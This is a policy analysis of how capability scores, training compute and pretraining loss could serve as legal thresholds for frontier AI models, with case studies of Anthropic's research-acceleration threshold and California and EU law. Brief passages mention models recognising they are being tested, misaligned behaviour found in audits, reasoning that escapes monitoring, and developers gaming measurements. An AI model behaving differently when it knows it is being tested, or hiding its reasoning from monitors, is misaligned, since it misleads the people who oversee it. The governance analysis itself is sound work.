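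Consumer price indices are better models for a capability measure because public agencies produce them. Congress refers to them dynamically, so tax brackets and Social Security payments change each year with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, without a vote on the Bureau's formulas. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the main index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, and the Bureau later changed some of its methods. Congress had anticipated revisions, and the tax code requires using the one most consistent with the index for 1986.

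But governments can also interfere with public statistics. In 2007, Argentina's government took control of the national statistics institute, which then reported inflation far below what independent economists measured. The low figures saved the government money on inflation-linked bonds. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. A government might similarly want to influence a capability score to protect a domestic AI company it favoured or punish one it disliked.

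### Safeguards a law could add

The most useful safeguard would be a public body that holds the tasks and data, approves each new edition and issues the official score, while METR or Epoch continues the research under contract. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR doesn't claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight, but is interested in supporting governments and other auditors who want to use its protocols. The UK's AI Security Institute already estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, so at least one government has staff who can do this work.

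Money shouldn't be a large obstacle. Timing thirty 40-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of expert work, which would cost $480,000 at $100 an hour. Political interference is the bigger risk. To limit that risk, the custodian could, for example, have a director with a fixed term and publish changes of method well before they affected anyone's legal status. Publishing the results and code would let outsiders notice if the official score diverged from their own calculations, as economists did in Argentina.

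A published specification would help whoever runs the test. For the ECI, it would list the benchmarks, the anchors, the sources of scores and the date of the data. For the time horizon, it would also need rules for deciding which runs count as cheating. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement, and that methods for measuring loss-of-control risk are far from settled. A specification lets a developer or a rival scientist identify the step they disagree with, though it can't make an immature method reliable.

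When the custodian adopts a new edition, it could adjust the legal threshold as Congress adjusted for the gap between LIBOR and its replacement. It would score several models near the threshold on both editions and, if they scored two points higher on the new one, raise the threshold by two points. Models far from the threshold would be a poor basis for the adjustment, because changing the tests can raise strong models' scores while lowering weak ones'.

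Using several accredited testers would reduce dependence on one organisation's staff. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, although SecureBio and Accenture may not have the skills to measure a time horizon. The regulator should choose the tester for each model, since a developer who chose its own could look for the most convenient result, as bond issuers did. The regulator could also give every tester the same model once a year and investigate any tester whose result differed widely from the rest. However, more testers would need copies of the private tasks, which would make leaks more likely.

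Averaging the testers' results wouldn't prevent manipulation altogether. Suppose the legal threshold is 160 and four testers give a model scores of 158, 160, 163 and 165. A rule like LIBOR's discards the highest and lowest scores and averages the other two, giving 161.5. If the tester who found 165 reports 157 instead, the rule discards that score, but the middle two are now 158 and 160, and the average falls to 159, below the threshold. The custodian would therefore have to check the test records as well as the scores.

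The law also needs a fallback for when no score is available. METR could lose its staff, Epoch could lose its main donor, or the best models could become too strong for the existing tests, as they were for METR's tests for six months in 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published no consumer price index for October 2025 because a government shutdown had stopped its staff from collecting prices. The Treasury's rules for inflation-linked bonds include a fallback for a missing month, which is a substitute index calculated from the last available 12-month change.

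Extending an old trend would work badly for a new AI model, which may be far above or below it. Until scores resumed, a safer rule would keep existing duties in force for models already covered and use training compute to decide which new models to cover. Before the law takes effect, the custodian should also secure the right to continue the measure. For the ECI, it would need Epoch's permission to publish scores under that name. For the time horizon, it would need a copy of METR's private tasks, because nobody could rerun the test without them.

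## Compute, pretraining loss and capability scores compared

A regulator without a capability score can use training compute instead, because a developer knows that number before it has a model to test. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. A company planning to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens can therefore calculate that it will use 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training, is available after the compute figure but before a capability score. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using it to limit AI development.

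### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that no other measure is as suitable for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Compute rises with capability and risk, developers can count it and know it early, and outsiders can verify it. The paper treats compute as an initial filter, not as a measure of danger. Crossing the threshold should lead to a notification and then to tests of the model, whose results should help decide which safeguards it needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) also defends this use of compute.

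Regulators can verify compute use because large training runs need a lot of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large run, so 20,000 of them would need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $139 million. An inspector could tell from a company's invoices whether it had used close to that much compute. A developer would also know if it had spent that much, so universities and small companies can tell that they are exempt without testing their models. Under a threshold in hours or ECI points, some of them would have to run tests.

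### More models above the threshold, and better ones below it

A first filter has to catch most of the models that matter without catching too many others, and a fixed threshold for training operations gets worse at both over time. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 17 months, and other developers later reach the same scale.

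*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. CSIS counted only three above 10^26 in May 2026. Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. It shares the weaknesses of other thresholds that move with the frontier.

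Developers need less compute over time to reach a given level of ability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed in 2019 for the same result, a drop of nearly half each year. The largest run used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the rate may be quite different for frontier models.

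Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold, and cites another study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and only 3.2-fold on a harder one. These figures describe the cost of running a model, and part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so they don't show how fast the training compute needed for a given score is falling. But a model that is cheap to run usually has fewer active parameters, and so takes fewer operations to train on the same text. Falling prices therefore suggest that good models are moving below the threshold.

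Anthropic provided more direct evidence in December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov had earlier guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but in a reply to that post he says he now thinks several of them took less than 10^26. His revision suggests that outsiders can verify compute only if they can see a developer's records.

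Nesov also points out that the statement does not rule out the Fable and Mythos models having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California law, but it does not have to publish a transparency report for a new model below the threshold. A company that kept every model below the threshold would have no duties under the law. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. By CSIS's count, that would have covered about 18 models in May 2026 instead of three.

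Lowering the compute threshold is a reasonable fix for now, but it won't last. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run. The developer would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and for generating training data, but a count of operations in the final run doesn't include that compute.

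### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pretraining loss responds to better data and designs as well as to more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The tester repeats this for every token in a long text and takes the average:

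loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the average itself is also known as log-perplexity.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed part of its own codebase that it keeps out of their training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the three models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

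*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November, proposes using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. These limits would be voluntary, but a legislature that wanted to limit progress could write a loss threshold into a statute.

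Loss has several advantages for this purpose. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and can often forecast it even earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A ban on training needs this kind of forecast, and forecasts of the time horizon and the ECI are less well established.

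A fixed limit on loss would also go out of date, possibly very soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, compared with about 17 months at the old one.

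The exact ratio is uncertain, and METR's plausible range is four to ten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI has little text to test on.

### What reinforcement learning adds

On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss figures in reply. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. Anthropic's index is its own version of the ECI, and the last column gives Epoch AI's independently calculated scores.

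| Model | Pretraining loss (developer's own test) | Anthropic's index | Epoch's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 (anchor) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | about 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

"Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

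A law that barred any OpenAI model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was much stronger. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and chose the benchmarks in its own index, so Epoch's scores are a useful check on that index. Epoch scores o3 more than nine points above GPT-4.5, and their 90% intervals don't overlap.

After a model has learned to predict text in pretraining, developers can use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. If a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem in 2% of attempts, reinforcement learning might raise that to 60% by training it to check its work and abandon approaches that aren't working. The pretraining loss would stay the same, because the developer measures it before reinforcement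 learning begins. Testing the finished model on the same text wouldn't capture the improvement either, since predicting the next word of a program is a different skill from finding out why the program crashes.

Total training compute includes reinforcement learning, and California's law counts it, but an operation used for reinforcement learning doesn't have the same effect as one used for pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, while a pass-or-fail task in reinforcement learning may take thousands or even millions of tokens to provide a single bit of information. Yet o3 scored about 18 points above GPT-4o on Epoch's index with almost the same loss. A regulator could not have worked out the size of that gain from either the number of operations or the amount of information.

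Pretraining loss and capability scores also follow different trends. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in that period. Mowshowitz notes how similar GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are on OpenAI's chart, though they are 27 points apart on Epoch's index. In 2026, loss began to fall much faster, but capability scores did not speed up to the same degree. Researchers haven't agreed on an explanation. Reinforcement learning may not yet have made full use of the better pretrained models, or the benchmarks may be too easy to show the gain.

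All this favours capability scores for any duty that depends on what a finished model can do. However, Kaplan's clearest examples date from 2024 and 2025, and loss matches capability scores more closely in recent figures for Anthropic's models. 机器之心 gives both a loss and an index score for seven Anthropic models since June 2026, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss also has the higher score. In the remaining pair, an unreleased model from August scored slightly below Claude Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss. Loss can therefore rank one company's models quite well while that company is improving its pretraining.

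Capability scores also have a weakness, because indices can disagree about frontier models. Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's index and 162.5 on Epoch's, a gap equal to about six months of progress. Different test settings may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models only in their publicly available form.

### Losses from different laboratories

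Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different texts, so their figures can't be compared. Claude 1, a long-outdated model from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's test, while GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models in the world, has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's, even though a lower loss is supposed to mean a better model. A single legal limit of, say, 0.70 would therefore be meaningless for Anthropic's models.

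Even on the same text, average loss per token can't be compared directly across companies, because they split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one company's software splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other's splits it into 20, the averages are 0.80 and 1.00. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that this affects OpenAI's own chart, since the company changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

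Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on a lot of code similar to the test text will predict that text better than an equally capable model trained on more biology. Patel and Han judged their small models by benchmark results because loss on one fixed text would have favoured the dataset most similar to it.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover are more optimistic in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They think a reasonable third party could fairly easily produce a shared dataset for all the leading companies. A secret collection of recent text from many fields would be better than each company's private test. However, a company would still score better if its training data happened to match the collection, and the custodian would have to replace the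 text as it leaked or aged, which would change the scale. Models also do better on benchmarks when the material is familiar, but testers at least give every company's finished model the same questions.

Pachocki acknowledges that comparing laboratories is difficult and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because parts of any text are unpredictable, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. A legislator therefore can't tell whether a loss of 0.70 is close to the minimum or far from it.

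### How developers might respond to a limit

A developer gives up almost nothing by making a model's loss look worse, because customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan lists several ways to do this, including changing the last part of pretraining, adding a second training goal, or leaving the model unfamiliar with the test's format. None of these has to make the model weaker after reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it would assign the first Z in the test a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

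An auditor would notice the missing letter. Larsen and colleagues expect subtler cheating, and want auditors to read the training code and data and to run extra training that brings out hidden ability. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could worsen its loss on the usual test.

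Kaplan argues that a capability score is safer because a company can lower it only by selling a worse product or by lying about the results. But a company that reports its own scores can also lower them by testing at a low reasoning setting or with a small budget. Once the model is on sale, an outside tester can retest it at full effort. Checking its pretraining loss would require the pretrained version, which companies rarely release.

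Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of different tasks, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to seek high scores by improper means. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, misaligned behaviour was less common in the models with stronger pretraining. Scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan admits that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

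Stronger pretraining also creates a safety problem by making models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning. A limit on loss would slow this trend, while a limit on a general capability score would slow it only indirectly.

Larsen and colleagues think companies may already have good enough pretrained models to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. If so, a cap on pretraining loss would not stop the development it was meant to delay. They also worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods that they couldn't fully use under the cap, so capabilities could jump if the cap ended or a company broke it. The same could happen under a cap on general capability, and the jump would probably be slightly larger, because a cap on loss lets companies use their progress in later training. They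 would still welcome limits on loss if an independent body judged compliance, preferably alongside limits on research into better pretraining.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would test models before release. This combination is harder to administer than a single number, but it suits the order in which the information arrives. A regulator could use planned compute to anticipate a large run, loss to judge whether the result is likely to be unusually strong, and a capability score to decide which duties apply to the finished model.

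### The measures against the tests

| Test | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the number is available | Before training, from the developer's plans | Forecast from small runs, measured after pretraining | At least one to two weeks after testers get the model | Once the model has four usable benchmark results |
| Comparable over time | Same unit, but it buys more ability each year | Only on an unchanged text | Changes when METR replaces tasks | Changes slightly with new results |
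| Works above today's best models | Yes | Yes, down to an unknown minimum | Only with longer tasks | Only with harder benchmarks |
| Precise near the threshold | Yes from company records, no from outside estimates | Unclear, since OpenAI's test text is small | Off by a factor of two or more | About three points either way at the frontier |
| Resists manipulation | Hard to falsify, but developers can stay just below | Cheap to make worse | Sensitive to effort and to the rule on cheating | Better, if the model has many independent results |
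| Tracks particular dangers | Loosely, and misses efficient models | Loosely, and misses reinforcement learning | Best for AI research and cyberattack | Best for scientific knowledge |
| Others can reproduce it | With access to company records | With the pretrained model and the test text | With METR's private tasks | The calculation, but not every benchmark result |

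## Ways to write a capability score into law

The closest thing to a working trigger of this kind is in Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, and much of the public evidence on whether the company has crossed it comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Attempts to apply that threshold in 2026 raised questions that a court would face if a legislature enacted something similar.

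### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, measured progress in "effective" training compute, which also counts gains from better methods, and compared it with the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024.

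The choice of baseline can decide the result. The highest ECI score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since. The industry as a whole had already more than doubled the earlier rate by 2025, but a company would need to gain 28 points a year to double the later one. Which baseline applies depends on when AI began to contribute "much" to research, and the policy's readers could reasonably disagree about that by a year or more.

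METR has examined Anthropic's evidence several times. In May, METR (2026) found that a February report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on an internal survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and its framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

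Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but omitted how close it was to two.

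METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the "early warning threshold". These views are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. A law could sensibly use such a threshold to require reports or outside evaluators, but crossing it would be weak grounds for shutting a model down.

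METR published its fuller assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate from Anthropic's index alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

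Given that interval, there is a roughly even chance that the rate on the index had doubled. A law that required the whole interval to be above two would not apply to Anthropic, but a law that required only a greater than 20% chance of doubling would.

The condition about the cause is just as sensitive to wording. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other factors for 0.2. Anthropic would then meet a test requiring that the pace has doubled and that automation plausibly explains the increase, but not one requiring that AI by itself has doubled the pace, since AI alone would have raised it only to 1.8.

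Including unreleased models also affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, someone could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump when Claude Mythos appeared. A regulator without access to a company's internal models would have had a much weaker case that the pace had changed.

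Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, telling METR that the redactions targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, but a court could not fine a company based on evidence the judge had never seen. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A statute could go further and give the regulator the unredacted evidence in confidence.

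*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. If the finding had triggered legal duties, a company in that position would have had a much stronger reason to refuse access or redact more.

### Whether California can enforce the threshold

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, as AGORA notes, and only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. Those frameworks must define capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, so California can already enforce a capability trigger that a company wrote for itself.

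Anthropic's acceleration threshold probably falls outside this rule. In December 2025 the company published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The duty to comply applies to the framework, so a promise that appears only in the policy would become enforceable if Anthropic copied it into the framework or referred to it there.

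Another obstacle is that the threshold concerns faster research, which is not among the kinds of conduct the act lists as sources of catastrophic risk. According to the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis of the bill, a catastrophic risk is a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from listed conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Faster research might lead to such conduct.

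SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers statements outside the framework too, so a company could be liable if it claimed to be below a voluntary threshold when its own data plainly put it above. Anthropic's August statement would be a poor test case, because its private estimate was also below two.

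A company can avoid a self-imposed trigger by rewriting it. SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A legislature could require a longer notice period for any change that raises or removes a capability threshold and keep the old threshold in force for models that have already crossed it.

### Openings in the laws already in force

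The EU could adopt a capability score without new legislation. Article 51(3) of the AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds by delegated act and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology changes. A delegated act is a rule the Commission makes under powers in existing legislation. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and can extend that by another three.

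The Commission could use this power to add a second presumption, for example that any model with an ECI of 155 or more has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. It could also use scores to designate models case by case. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating models below the compute threshold, which include benchmarks and a model's level of autonomy. METR's time horizon would be natural evidence of autonomy. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations could also offer a low score to rebut the existing presumption, since the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes rebuttal as showing that a model is inferior to the most advanced ones.

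The easiest way to begin is to use a score as evidence in individual cases. An error would affect one company, which could contest it, and the Commission would learn how well scores withstand challenges before relying on one for the whole market.

California's procedure is weaker because the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition of a frontier model each year, but only the legislature can adopt it. According to a 2024 analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 1047 would at one stage have let a new Frontier Model Division update the definition of a "covered model" from 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) stresses that California's choices in implementing SB 53 matter to the rest of the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have already copied California's compute threshold, as has the draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act.

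A modest change would require developers to report the scores but attach no other duties to them. In July 2025 the California State Assembly described amendments to SB 53 under which developers would state their capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. Each company defines its thresholds in its own terms, so outsiders can't easily compare them. If transparency reports also had to give an ECI and a time horizon, with the settings used, regulators would have several years of results before anyone proposed a legal threshold. Companies would have little reason to lower their scores at first, but they might do so once they expected a legal threshold.

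### Proposals and bills

In an August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, Michelle Lopes Maldonado calls on Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, set the definition. CAISI would consult companies, write a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and update it regularly. Maldonado objects to compute thresholds partly because they cover more models over time than legislators intended. She cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

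The proposal doesn't specify a measure. Its emphasis on relevant capabilities suggests tests of cyberattack or biology skills more than a general score, but someone would still have to decide which models to test. The federal body could use the ECI to make that decision and the specific tests to make later ones.

California legislators introduced two major bills on 7 December 2026. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one of them, AB 1, the ASSURE Act, as a tougher version of SB 53. It would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and place outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk, which would bring the law's subject much closer to what thresholds like Anthropic's cover.

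AB 1 still uses compute to determine whom the law covers. But embedded evaluators would see internal models early and could measure them at full effort, and a later capability trigger would need both.

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is intended to slow AI development. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could cap the compute used to build more capable systems, delay a company's internal use of models that automate research, and require a minimum share of compute for reducing risks. It would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options before taking any of these steps.

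Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Both accounts describe limits on compute and internal use, none based on a capability score. Mowshowitz thinks the bill might also allow speed limits and "even absolute limits on capability advancement", which the government could change over time. To enforce a capability limit, officials would need some measure of capability, and the ECI would be an obvious candidate.

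A cap on the share of compute a company can use for self-improvement doesn't limit progress, because the company can add compute or use it more efficiently. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and the state lets it use 30% for self-improvement. If the company doubles its data centre capacity, the same 30% gives it 60 units instead of 30. If its methods also become twice as efficient, the effective amount is four times what it was, and the company has still obeyed the law. The office could at least use a capability score to check whether the cap was working, even if no company's duties depended on the score.

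### How each design fails

*A fixed threshold* is the easiest design to draft and the quickest to go out of date, unless it marks a level of capability that stays dangerous. A sunset date can force legislators to revisit it. For example, a threshold of 170 might expire after two years unless they renewed it. But if they were deadlocked when the date arrived, the threshold would expire and the law would cover nobody.

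*A threshold relative to the frontier* keeps up with progress but makes one company's duties depend on another's releases. Legislators could reduce this problem with a time lag, for example by covering any model that scores at least as high as the best model of twelve months earlier. That score would already be public, so a developer would know the threshold before it finished training, and a rival's sudden advance would not affect the threshold for a year. On Epoch's trend, the threshold for January 2027 would be about 156, below the score of every model from Gemini 3.7 Flash (157.1) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5).

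The law would still ignore a new model that was only as capable as the best of three years earlier, however dangerous it was.

Senator Josh Becker, who introduced SB 27, said it would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them. A law could similarly cover a fixed number of developers and use a capability score to rank them. The ECI is better suited to ranking than to most other uses, but the fifth and sixth companies may have very different duties even though their scores differ by less than the margin of error.

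*A rebuttable presumption* lets a developer show that the score is misleading for its model. This is fair to a company whose model does well on benchmarks but can't do much else. But the company controls most of the evidence about its model and would present whatever helped it. A regulator with ten staff might accept a weak rebuttal because it lacked the resources to repeat the tests. The law could require rebuttals to rest on tests by someone the regulator chose. A presumption also doesn't cover dangerous models that score below the line, so the regulator needs the power to designate them, as the Commission has.

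*A score combined with compute* can cover fewer models than either test alone if the law joins the two with "and", or more if it joins them with "or". Suppose that 20 of 100 new models deserve scrutiny and the other 80 are harmless. A compute threshold covers 14 of the 20 and 15 of the 80, while a score threshold covers 16 of the 20 and 10 of the 80. A law that requires a model to meet both thresholds covers 12 of the 20 and five of the 80. A law that requires only one covers 18 of the 20 and 20 of the 80.

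| Rule | Models that deserve scrutiny, out of 20 | Harmless models, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 14 | 15 |
| Score only | 16 | 10 |
| Compute or score | 18 | 20 |
| Compute and score | 12 | 5 |

A law that only orders further tests should cover models that exceed either the capability threshold or the compute threshold, since testing a harmless model is a small burden. A law that imposes expensive safeguards might cover only models that exceed both, but it would then exempt any efficient model below the compute threshold, however capable. Several of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been exempt under a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

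Legislators could also use a compute threshold to determine which models must be tested, then use the scores to determine which developers have further duties. This spares small developers the cost of testing. However, a capable model that falls below the compute threshold would not have to be tested, so AB 1's lower threshold would suit this design better than SB 53's.

*A score that an agency sets* can change with the technology without a new vote. But the agency may lack staff, face pressure from the companies it consults, or change its policy after an election. A changeable score also makes it harder for developers to plan. If the agency just copies a private organisation's latest figure, the law faces the courts' limits on private delegation. Legislators could give the agency a range, such as 155 to 165, and require it to publish its reasons for each change.

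*A limit on the rate of change* is the hardest to measure, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain scores. Suppose a developer's best model scores 160, plus or minus 3, and its successor six months later scores 167, also plus or minus 3. If the errors are independent, the gain is 7 points, plus or minus about 4.2 (the square root of 3² + 3²). That is a yearly rate of 14 points, plus or minus 8.5. The regulator couldn't tell whether the developer was progressing at 6 points a year or 22.

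Measuring over a full year halves the margin, but the regulator then learns about a dangerous acceleration up to a year late. Using many models reduces the margin more, and testing both models on the same benchmarks removes some shared errors. METR did both in its work on Anthropic's index, and its interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

A speed limit also has to specify whether it applies to each company's progress or only to models that set a new record. A limit on each company would protect the leader from competition, because it would slow down companies that are catching up. A company 20 points behind the leader can catch up quickly by copying known methods, without making the most capable AI any more capable. If the limit applied only to record-setting models, the leader could stay within it by releasing small improvements while using much stronger models internally. The limit would therefore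 have to count internal models from the day the company started using them.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below uses the ECI to decide which models must be tested for particular dangers. It combines a fixed threshold, yearly revisions by an agency, and training compute for models without a score.

> **Covered models**
>
> 1. *Coverage.* A model is a covered model if the Agency finds a probability above 20% that its score is at least 160. It remains a covered model until the Agency decides otherwise. A developer shall submit every covered model to the dangerous-capability tests in Schedule 2.
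>
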